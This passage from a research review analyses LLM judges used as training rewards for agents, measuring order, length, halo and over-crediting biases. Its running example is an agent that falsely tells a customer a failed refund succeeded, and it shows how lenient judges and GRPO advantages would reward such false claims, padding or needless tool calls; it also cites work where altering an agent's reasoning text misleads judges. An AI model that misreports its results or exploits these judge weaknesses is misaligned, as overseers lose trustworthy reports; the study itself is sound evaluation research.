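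At the shop, a judge should therefore be most reliable on whether the refund went through and whether the other order is still active. Courtesy is a matter of degree and taste, so the judge's agreement with people would have to be compared with people's agreement with each other. The judge's reliability on honesty is harder to predict, because checking a closing message against a payment error is concrete, but the judge has to find the error first. None of the five studies had people label the honesty of an agent's final report, so there is no direct evidence on this criterion, which may matter most when the agent is rewarded for appearing to succeed.

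### Does agreement make a good reward?

Developers often cite agreement with people as the reason to trust a judge as a reward. Wang and colleagues tested whether this inference holds for phone agents. They used GRPO to train UI-TARS-7B, a small open agent, on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, with eight attempts per task. The training runs differed only in the source of the reward, which was either AndroidWorld's own checker or the simple judge with one of three models. They then used the checker to measure how often the trained agents succeeded.

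| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Success on easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, and Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark carries over to training. This is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited. The comparison favors the checker because it supplied both the reward and the final score, and the researchers treat its result as an upper bound. That leaves three judges, two of which are equally accurate. The researchers also appear to have trained only one agent per reward, since their three random seeds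 apply to the evaluation. Each figure for all tasks comes from 348 attempts and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's 80.2%, and the agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better on easy tasks. This fits the idea that false acceptances are especially harmful in training, because they reward failure directly. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

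Precision mattered much less for ranking agents. Across the 30 judges, how well a judge reproduced the human ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.90 with its F1 and zero with its precision. A judge chosen because it ranks agents well may therefore not be the best one for training.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether a given error rate is harmful depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures. If the agent truly succeeds with probability p, its average reward is

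R = pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

The best phone judge accepts about 96% of successful attempts (t) and about 15% of failed ones (f), so an agent with success rate p gets an expected reward of R = 0.15 + 0.81p. If t and f stay fixed, the agent can raise its expected reward only by succeeding more often. Random errors then slow training without changing its direction, though they can slow it a lot on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only about a quarter of the attempts this judge accepts are real successes.

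In practice, f depends on what the agent does. For example, an untrained agent might fail to issue 100 refunds, falsely promise the money in 20 cases and admit the failure in the other 80. If the judge accepts 12 of the false promises and 4 of the admissions, it accepts 16% of the failures overall, which is close to the figure for the best phone judge. A study of the untrained agent would report only this 16%. But the average reward is 0.60 for a false promise and 0.05 for an admission, so training makes false promises more common, and the share of failures that the judge accepts rises towards 60%.

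There is good evidence that judges' errors follow patterns. Wang and colleagues looked for trajectories that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL they found 78, of which 71 were failures that the designs accepted. Most often the agent had ignored a condition, such as that a car park be the "nearest", or had finished only part of the task. With GPT-5-mini they found 48, of which 30 were successes that the designs rejected, often because they relied on the final screen and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. An agent trained on Qwen's verdicts could earn rewards for skipping conditions, whichever design the developers chose.

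A judge's errors also vary with the agent it evaluates. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues overestimated the Llama agent's success rate by 5 points and the Qwen agent's by 19. In iOSWorld, the judge's kappa was 0.77 on trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash. Jang and colleagues partly attribute the two lower values to smaller samples, of 32 trajectories each, and less careful labelling. Even so, variation between agents matters for training, because each update changes the agent in whatever direction the judge rewards. None of the five studies measured agreement again on trajectories from an agent that had trained against the judge.

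### Agreement within a task

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, while these studies pool their verdicts over many tasks. A judge can therefore be accurate in these studies without being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest. A judge that only recognises which tasks are easy would be 100% accurate. Once the agent begins to succeed at some attempts on the hard tasks, this judge would still give every attempt in a group the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from that group.

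A lenient judge that adds two points to every score looks inaccurate, but the extra points don't affect GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean. For training, it would be more informative to have people rank several of the current policy's attempts at the same task and check how often the judge ranks them in the same order.

Rare faults are hard to study in any of these ways. Only 72 of AgentRewardBench's more than 1,100 test trajectories had side effects. If the shop's agent damaged another order in 1% of its attempts, people would have to label about 5,000 random attempts to find 50 cases. With 50 cases, an estimated recall of 80% could still be off by about 11 percentage points either way. Planting harmful actions in trajectories would require less labeling, but planted faults may be easier to spot than those an agent produces by itself.

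## Order, length and the agent's own account: three biases in scoring

A judge is biased if its score on a criterion changes because of something irrelevant to that criterion. Researchers measure a bias by changing only the irrelevant thing. If x is the original input, x′ the changed one and s the judge's score, the bias is the average of s(x′) − s(x). At the shop, the tests would look like this:

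| Possible bias | What the test changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of attempts | Which of two attempts the judge reads first | Both attempts |
| Order of score options | Whether the list of scores starts with 1, 5 or another number | The attempt and the description of each score |
| Order of criteria | Where courtesy stands in the rubric | The attempt and the criteria |
| Length | Padding that adds no information | Everything the agent achieved |
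| The agent's account | Whether the closing message claims a refund or admits that it failed | Everything the agent did before that message |

Which information is irrelevant depends on the criterion. The agent's claim that the money is on its way is no evidence of success, but the judge has to assess that claim when scoring honesty.

### Which attempt comes first

When comparing two attempts, early judges often favoured one because of its position, first or second. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cites earlier tests in which changing a response's position shifted its win rate by up to 25 percentage points.

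Newer judges do better on average, at least with single answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, for which the only fair verdict is a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers never differed by more than 0.04. Identical answers are an easy test, though, because the match is easy to detect. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges always chose answer A.

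A judge can show little order bias on average and still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. KC took good answers, damaged copies of them by dropping sentences or altering numbers, and showed each pair to a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, in both orders. In English, the undamaged answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, but the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the pairs. The changes largely cancelled out in the average because some favoured the first answer and others the second.

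The usual remedy for order bias is to run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts then takes 56 comparisons instead of 28. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models with human preference labels, Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points, which could be due to chance.

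On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, the same remedy lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. It can only lower agreement on a benchmark like this, because every tie counts as an error, while a single reading would get some of those pairs right. A tie does less harm in training, where giving both attempts the same credit wastes a comparison but doesn't reward the worse attempt.

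### The order of score options and criteria

A judge that scores one attempt at a time avoids this problem, but its prompt still contains lists. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) note that choosing a score from a list of descriptions resembles answering a multiple-choice question. They tested whether six open models favour particular positions in the list when scoring single texts such as chat answers, stories and news summaries.

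Xu and colleagues tested for position bias by having the judge score every text with ten versions of the list of scores. Five rotate the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotate its reverse. Every score appears exactly twice in every place, so a judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. Counting choices from a single order wouldn't reveal the bias, because if most texts deserve a 4 and the 4 always comes fourth, a fair judge will mostly choose the fourth option.

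On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each option close to 20% of the time. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge.

Most of the judges showed a stronger position preference with two or nine options than with three or five. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's result works out at about 59% for its favoured position. This doesn't rule out yes-or-no checklists, because the two-option lists used descriptions selected from a five-point scale. A middling text may have fitted neither description, and their order could then have influenced the choice. This is less likely with a narrow item such as "the other order is still active".

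Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better, and ten random orders worked about as well as the ten balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge's scores were mostly the same each time.

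The order of the criteria matters too. Xu and colleagues had the same six judges score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They rotated the list in the same way and tested whether each judge's score on each criterion depended on the criterion's position in the list. It did in 58 of 60 tests.

The size of the shifts is more informative than the number of significant tests, because with hundreds of texts even a tiny shift can be significant. Averaged over the criteria, the gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest single gap was 0.80 points. The prompt told the judges to give scores without explanations, so judges that justify each score may behave differently.

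The balanced remedy needs two readings per criterion, or 12 for the stories and 8 for the summaries. It clearly improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 cases compared with the same number of readings in one fixed order, raising the correlation by at most 0.09. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

For agents, this remedy takes a lot of compute. With the shop's four criteria, a group of eight attempts would need 64 readings of whole trajectories instead of 8. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would take 32 readings and would remove the effect of criterion order entirely.

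An option that takes less computation is to score each report with the criteria in their original and reversed order, then average the results. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that did this in an evaluation campaign, where teams built automatic scorers for research reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens. The team found that changing the order of the criteria moved its scores far more than repeated runs did, though the overview doesn't give the size of the difference. Its scores had the best overall agreement with human raters, but the runner-up was almost as good with a different method (a rank correlation of 0.702 against 0.707), so the averaging may not explain the result.

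Averaging scores over a list of criteria and its reverse evens out some position effects but not others. With four criteria, reversing the list moves a criterion from place k to place 5 − k, so every criterion has an average place of 2.5. If scores change by the same amount from each place to the next, all four criteria end up with the same shift. But if the judge treats only the first place differently, the first and last criteria each get half of that shift and the middle two get none.

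A policy can't change the order of the rubric, so it can't directly learn to exploit order bias. GRPO also cancels out any shift in score that is the same for every attempt, but the shifts may differ between attempts. When Xu and colleagues compared scores averaged over ten orders of the score options with scores from a single order, the top-scoring answer of four differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences probably come from ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores, which are often equal, while averaged scores rarely are.

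Giving each attempt in a group its own random order can also worsen the problem. Two equally good attempts might then differ by 0.4 points only because of the order, and in a group of two, GRPO would turn that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. It is safer to use the same order for the whole group and draw a new one for the next task.

Minimum scores are more vulnerable to position bias, because even a constant shift can change which trajectories pass. If a trajectory needs at least a 3 for honesty and the criterion's position in the rubric adds half a point, some trajectories with misleading closing messages will pass when they should fail. The policy then learns a lower standard of honesty than the developers wrote down.

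### Length and completeness

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, were among the first to report verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to score longer answers more highly. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that prefers them may be rewarding length, completeness or both.

Soumik used two tests on single answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. The first paired each of 50 answers with a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated but added no new facts. The second paired each of 25 thorough answers with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors length itself should prefer the longer answer in both tests, while one that favors completeness should prefer it only in the second.

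All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in at least 88% of cases, but they disagreed on whether the padded answer was better than the original. The table gives the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the original, alongside the results of a similar test of formatting.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
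| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer. Claude's net difference was only six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence of a real bias against longer answers. The net differences of 22 pairs for Llama and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro are much stronger evidence of a bias towards padding.

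Such a test is easy to get wrong. The padded answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier version of Soumik's analysis confused the answer's position with its length. The figures above come from the corrected version, which checks which answer was longer.

Averaged across four of the five judges, formatting had a larger effect than length. Claude resisted padding but was still swayed by headings and bullet points. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this preference somewhat, for example from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the remedies Soumik tried consistently reduced the preference for padding.

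### Long trajectories

An agent can make a trajectory longer by writing more or by taking more steps. KC adapted the padding test to measure the effect of extra steps. The test appends redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory, and the judge then chooses between the original and the padded version, in both orders. The trajectory-length bias is the share of verdicts that favor the padded version.

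KC defines this test but reports results only for text answers padded with repeated sentences. The Qwen2.5-7B judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Each set of 40 verdicts is based on ten original answers, so the gap between languages is only suggestive.

KC also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into a reliability score, but its penalty for length bias applies only when a judge prefers the padded version more than half the time. As a result, Hindi has both the worst length bias and the highest reliability score of the four languages tested. Developers who use the tool should look at the separate figures.

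It also matters which steps the trajectory test repeats. Repeating a look-up at the shop changes nothing, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice. The judge would then be right to give the longer version a lower score for the side effect.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories from tool-using agents. In each pair, one trajectory is better at planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests or recognising that the available tools don't help. A panel of three language models scored the trajectories to produce the labels. Two people checked a sample and agreed well with each other (κ between 0.71 and 0.86). The best judge, Qwen-Plus, picked the better trajectory 70% of the time.

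The judges' accuracy was fairly stable when the input was shorter than 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. This drop does not necessarily show a preference for long attempts, because in most categories the two attempts in a pair had nearly the same average length.

Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that read both attempts in one prompt, and more gradually for reward models that score one attempt at a time. No attempt in the benchmark is longer than 30,000 tokens, so the longest inputs must contain two unusually long attempts. There are probably few such inputs, so the exact accuracy in that range deserves little weight.

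Wang and colleagues also read the judges' mistakes and found what they call "effort bias". When tools were of no use, judges often marked down an agent that answered directly and preferred one that made needless tool calls. They also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it only repeated the failed call. The paper gives no rates for these patterns, so they are evidence that the bias exists but don't show how common it is.

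Length bias is hard to measure from ordinary runs because long trajectories are often failures. A stuck agent tends to continue until it reaches its step limit. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 80% of its short attempts and 20% of its long ones. A fair judge would give average success scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A judge that wrongly added 0.2 to every long attempt would give 0.8 and 0.4, and would still appear biased against length.

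Length and quality are linked in one Plan-RewardBench category, safety, where the better inputs average 1,219 tokens and the worse ones 2,233, perhaps because refusing a harmful request takes fewer steps than carrying it out. A judge could do well on these tasks just by preferring the shorter attempt. General-purpose judges ranged from 41% to 85% on the 51 safety pairs, but how much of that range comes from length can't be determined from these scores.

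Training on a judge that gives longer trajectories higher scores would teach the shop's agent to write longer messages and look up orders it has already seen. The extra steps cost money, and each gives the agent another chance to change something by mistake. Developers do see responses get longer during training, as a later section discusses. A judge biased toward short trajectories would teach the agent to leave things out, possibly including the fact that the refund failed.

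Even a judge with no preference about length can encourage long attempts if it is less accurate on them. With the best phone judge in the previous section, an agent with success rate p has an expected reward of 0.15 + 0.81p. If that judge guessed on very long attempts and accepted half of them, an agent that succeeds less than 43% of the time would earn more by making every attempt very long, whether or not the extra steps helped.

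### Taking the agent's word

Over-crediting means marking an unmet criterion as met, especially because the agent said it was met. In one example from Lù and colleagues' error analysis, a judge repeated an agent's false claim to have applied a search filter. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only a web agent's reasoning text can mislead judges.

Hiding the agent's words from the judge wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges only the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but the judges still accepted many failed attempts. The researchers call this tendency to approve of whatever the agent did "agreement bias".

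They tested it on about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena for web tasks and OSWorld for desktop tasks. The agents succeeded in 47% of the web attempts and 22% of the desktop attempts. Each judge labelled a trajectory a success, a partial success or a failure, and the researchers counted partial success as failure. They compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' checking programs, after correcting errors in the web checks.

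Most judges recognised about 90% of the successes but missed a large share of the failures. GPT-5 caught the most failures, at 78%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% and Gemini 2.5 Lite only 34%. In one kind of error, a user wanted the cheapest product of some type, and the agent put the first search result in the cart and stopped. The judge accepted this even though the agent hadn't compared prices or checked out.

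The experiment didn't change one irrelevant thing and hold the rest constant, so this doesn't strictly meet the definition of bias above. Some failures are hard to see in screenshots. But the errors were mostly in one direction, and the judges often wrote reasoning that explained away the agent's mistakes. The problem was worse when the agent was strong compared with the judge, which is a concern for training because the agent improves while the judge usually stays the same.

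Several common remedies did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks. It caught 44% of failures with a plain prompt, 47% with step-by-step reasoning, 53% with a rubric written for web tasks, and 48% with a majority vote over eight answers. Voting helps when a judge's individual answers are usually right, but on failed attempts this judge's answers were right only about half the time.

The choice of labels also mattered. When the judge had to choose between success and failure, it caught only 36%. A "partial success" label seems to let a judge mark down a flawed attempt that it would otherwise pass.

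### Describing success before judging it

Andrade and colleagues' remedy splits the judgment into two steps:

1. The judge gets the task and the first screenshot, but nothing the agent did. It describes how someone would normally complete such a task.
2. The judge gets the full trajectory together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

The judge writes the description before it reads the trajectory. For the duplicate order, it might write that the payment system should confirm the refund and that one of the two orders should remain active. This gives it specific things to look for in the trajectory. Doing both steps in a single prompt worked less well, because the judge tended to fit its description to what the agent had done.

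The table shows results for five of the judges, before and after the change. The last column is t − f from the previous section, the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts.

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes recognised | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
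| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 0.64 → 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved most. The share of failures it caught rose by 25 points, and its accuracy rose by 14. Stricter judging alone doesn't explain the judges' gains, because a judge that rejected more attempts at random would lose successes as fast as it caught failures, and t − f would shrink. Gemini 2.5 Flash with two steps provides about as much signal as GPT-5 with one.

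Most of the judges rejected a few more successes. Andrade and colleagues attribute part of this to lenient checking programs. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the program accepts the purchase, while the two-step judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices. Whether that rejection is an error depends on what the developers want. A reward based on this judge would favour agents that visibly check their work, even when checking doesn't change the outcome.

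The researchers also used the judges to give agents feedback during tasks. On VisualWebArena, success rose from 45% without a judge to 46% with the one-step judge and 54% with the two-step judge. On OSWorld, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The agents' weights didn't change, so these results don't show what would happen if the verdicts were used as a training reward.

### Rubrics built from true outcomes

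Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce over-crediting by improving the rubric itself. Their system, RubricForge, uses attempts whose true outcome an executable check has already established:

1. It starts with a generic rubric, and a judge uses it to pass or fail a batch of attempts.
2. A language model receives the rubric, the attempts that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. It rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence that would have led to the right verdict.
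3. The system keeps the new rubric if it agrees with the true outcomes of a separate validation set at least as well as the best rubric so far.
4. After a fixed number of judgments, it freezes the best rubric, which can then score new attempts without access to the environment.

The process produced five criteria for the customer-service tasks of τ-bench: whether the agent identified the customer, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly.

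Quinn and colleagues tested the frozen rubric on 62 new attempts, of which 52 had failed. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the agent and the judge. The judge passed 9 of the 52 failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the frozen one. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as about half as many. When four labelled examples were added to the generic rubric, the judge passed 17 of them.

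In all three failures that only the new rubric caught, the agent gave a false or incomplete account of what happened. In one, the booking system returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the flight was "successfully booked". This is nearly the same as the shop's failed refund.

The result is a promising illustration but weak evidence. It rests on three attempts, and the overall difference in agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the judge passed 22 of 47 failures, only one fewer than before.

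The judge was also too weak to provide a useful reward with either rubric. It recognised 2 of the 10 successful attempts, so t is 0.20. f is 0.17 for the generic rubric and 0.12 for the new one, so t − f rises from about 0.03 to about 0.08. An agent that went from never succeeding to always succeeding would gain less than 0.1 in average reward. A stronger judge might make much better use of such a rubric, but the study didn't test one.

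The judge failed the unsuccessful booking mainly on the criterion about identifying the customer, which has little to do with a payment error. The overall verdict was right, but a reward that used the separate scores would have penalised the wrong behaviour.

In training, over-crediting does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, but the judge passes the one that claims success. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, including any that admitted the failure. The group has no successful attempt to offset this, so the policy learns to claim success, which is far easier than learning to get the refund through.

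Such groups would be common even with good judges. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one step, which passes 45% of failures, would pass at least one attempt in 99% of these groups. With two steps, it would do so in 89%, and GPT-5 with two steps would do so in 67%.

GRPO also undoes part of the benefit of a better judge. If the judge passes four of the eight failures, each of the four gets an advantage of +1, for a total of 4. If it passes only one, that one gets an advantage of 2.65. Removing three-quarters of the false passes therefore reduces the total advantage given to false claims by only about a third, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage of the remaining one.

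## Inconsistency across criteria

A multi-criteria judge can also make errors in how its scores relate to one another. Separate scores are useful only if each measures its own criterion. In Quinn and colleagues' tests, a judge marked down a failed booking mainly for not identifying the customer, although the real fault was a payment error. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from essays and single answers, not agent trajectories.

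### Four things to keep apart

At the shop, four different things could make the scores for success, honesty and courtesy look suspiciously alike, or make an overall verdict look wrong:

- True correlation: the criteria go together in the agent's behaviour. When a refund goes through, the agent has no failure to hide, so successful attempts also tend to end with honest messages. Even a perfect judge would give correlated scores.
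- The halo effect: a general impression, or the view of one criterion, leaks into the other scores. The agent promises money that isn't coming, but does so very warmly, and the judge gives it a 4 for honesty instead of a 1.
- Interference: the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt. The judge fails the closing message when honesty is the only criterion, but passes the same message when it also has to score success and courtesy.
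- Implicit reweighting: the overall verdict ignores the stated weights. The rubric counts success three times as much as courtesy and the judge scores both correctly, but it still rates a polite failure above a curt success.

Each of these needs a different test. Human labels or executable checks can show how far two criteria are truly correlated. Developers can find interference by keeping the trajectory and one criterion fixed while changing the rest of the rubric. They can find reweighting by fitting the overall verdicts to the criterion scores and comparing the fitted weights with the stated ones.

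Halo is the hardest to isolate because it looks like true correlation between criteria. For instance, it was unclear from the SOTOPIA scores whether friendlier agents reached more of their goals or GPT-4o only rated them as if they had.

### Separating halo from true correlation

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human raters in 1920, and educational researchers have since developed ways to estimate it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied one of them to language models that grade essays. It starts with a model of how an essay gets its scores:

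log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of score k. The essay's overall quality is θ, the judge's severity is α and the difficulty of the criterion is δ. The term ρ allows for differences between repeated runs, and τₖ is the difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k. The estimate of halo then takes three steps:

1. Fit the model to all the raters' scores. This gives an expected score for every essay, judge and criterion.
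2. Subtract the expected score from the actual one and standardise the result. This is the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria and average these correlations. The average is the judge's residual halo.

Suppose the model predicts that an attempt at the shop will get a 2 for honesty and a 4 for courtesy, and the judge gives a 3 and a 5. Both residuals are +1. If the judge's residuals on the two criteria are positively correlated over many attempts, the judge has a halo effect that the attempts' overall quality doesn't explain.

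The method has two weaknesses because it describes quality with a single number. It counts a real correlation between two criteria as halo when the correlation comes from something other than overall quality. It also misses halo that all the raters share, because the model absorbs it into θ.

Sunkavalli audited 12 judges on 977 Portuguese essays that students wrote as practice for ENEM, a Brazilian exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five criteria, giving all five scores in one call without written reasoning. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting the data, though no outside party can confirm the date.

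The judges' scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 before the adjustment for overall quality. The mean residual halo after it was 0.26, so overall quality explains much of the raw correlation. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Correlation with human total | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
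| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | 0.49 |

These judges agree with human scores about equally well, but the worst judge's halo effect is three times the best judge's. Agreement on the total score is therefore little evidence of whether a judge scores each criterion independently. The halo effect can also rise or fall between versions of a model. It was lower in Llama 4 Maverick than in Llama 3.3, but nearly doubled from Nova Lite (0.25) to Nova 2 Lite.

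Whether judges have more of a halo than people is unclear. In the comparison that Sunkavalli had registered, the judges' mean of 0.26 exceeded a human baseline of 0.15 by just over the required margin of 0.10. But the human figures came from different essays, in English, and differed greatly between two sets of them (0.00 to 0.07 on one and 0.26 on the other). Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters and estimated everyone's halo together:

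| Essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set, but the human raters' figures rose sharply from the first comparison to the second, although their scores hadn't changed. A likely reason is that 11 judges and only two people determined θ in the second comparison, so the method counted any impression that the two people shared but the judges didn't as halo. This may have favoured the judges. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved.

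### What correlated scores do to the reward

Correlation reduces how much extra information each criterion adds. If k scores have the same variance and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k times that of a single score. For n independent scores, it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of criteria:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three criteria that correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to 3 / 2.8 = 1.07 independent criteria. Adding more criteria at the same correlation barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1 / 0.9 = 1.11.

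If the criteria really are correlated in the trajectories, this redundancy does no harm by itself. Correlated errors by the judge are more serious because they cancel out less. If all of the residuals in Sunkavalli's audit were errors, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that errors on five criteria cancel out only about as well as 2.4 independent errors.

Two criteria can also be highly correlated and still differ on the attempts that matter most. Honesty and success may agree in 95% of the shop's attempts, but the other 5% include the failures that the agent honestly admits. Without a separate honesty score, those admitted failures would earn no more than the ones it lies about.

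The four refund attempts from the discussion of aggregation show how halo can affect training. Suppose the courtesy score c, which ranges from 0 to 1, shifts the other three scores toward it, so that a criterion with true score t gets (1 − h)t + hc, where h is the strength of the halo. The table gives the GRPO advantages when a program adds the four scores with equal weights.

| Attempt | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
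|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean success, curt | +1.36 | +1.00 | −0.63 |
| B: refund made but wrong order also cancelled, polite | +0.39 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| C: refund failed, false promise, very polite | −1.36 | −1.00 | +0.63 |
| D: refund failed, honest about it | −0.39 | −1.00 | −1.26 |

At h = 0.2, the judge no longer distinguishes the clean success from the attempt that cancelled the wrong order, or the lie from the honest admission. At h = 0.5, training favours the lie over the clean success. The official weight of courtesy is still 25%, but its effective weight is 40% at h = 0.2 and 62.5% at h = 0.5. These values of h are illustrative, and a residual halo of 0.26 can't be converted into a value of h.

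The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was severity, with average scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. GRPO cancels constant differences of this kind, but not halo, which varies from attempt to attempt. Normalising each criterion separately, as GDPO does, doesn't remove halo either, because the shared impression still counts once under every criterion.

### Overall verdicts and their hidden weights

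Implicit reweighting matters when the judge's overall rating serves as the reward. If a program instead adds up the scores for each criterion, it applies the stated weights, although halo effects can still distort how much each criterion counts.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a baseline model's. Each judge gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. Across the models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

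This could be reweighting, with the judge basing its verdict on style, or halo, with the verdict colouring the style score. A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers of one model and measured how much its overall score fell:

| Change to the answers | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
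| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowered scores far more for sarcasm than for a false statement. Sarcasm was the larger change, since it affected the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. But the shop's problem is also a single false sentence, about the refund, in an otherwise polite conversation.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts on the same benchmark. They had each judge score five criteria and give an overall verdict o in one pass, then fitted a regression:

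oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the score of answer i on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight the judge seems to give that criterion, and εᵢ is whatever the criteria don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, but explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance in overall verdicts. The table gives the share of that variance that the better version left unexplained.

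| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
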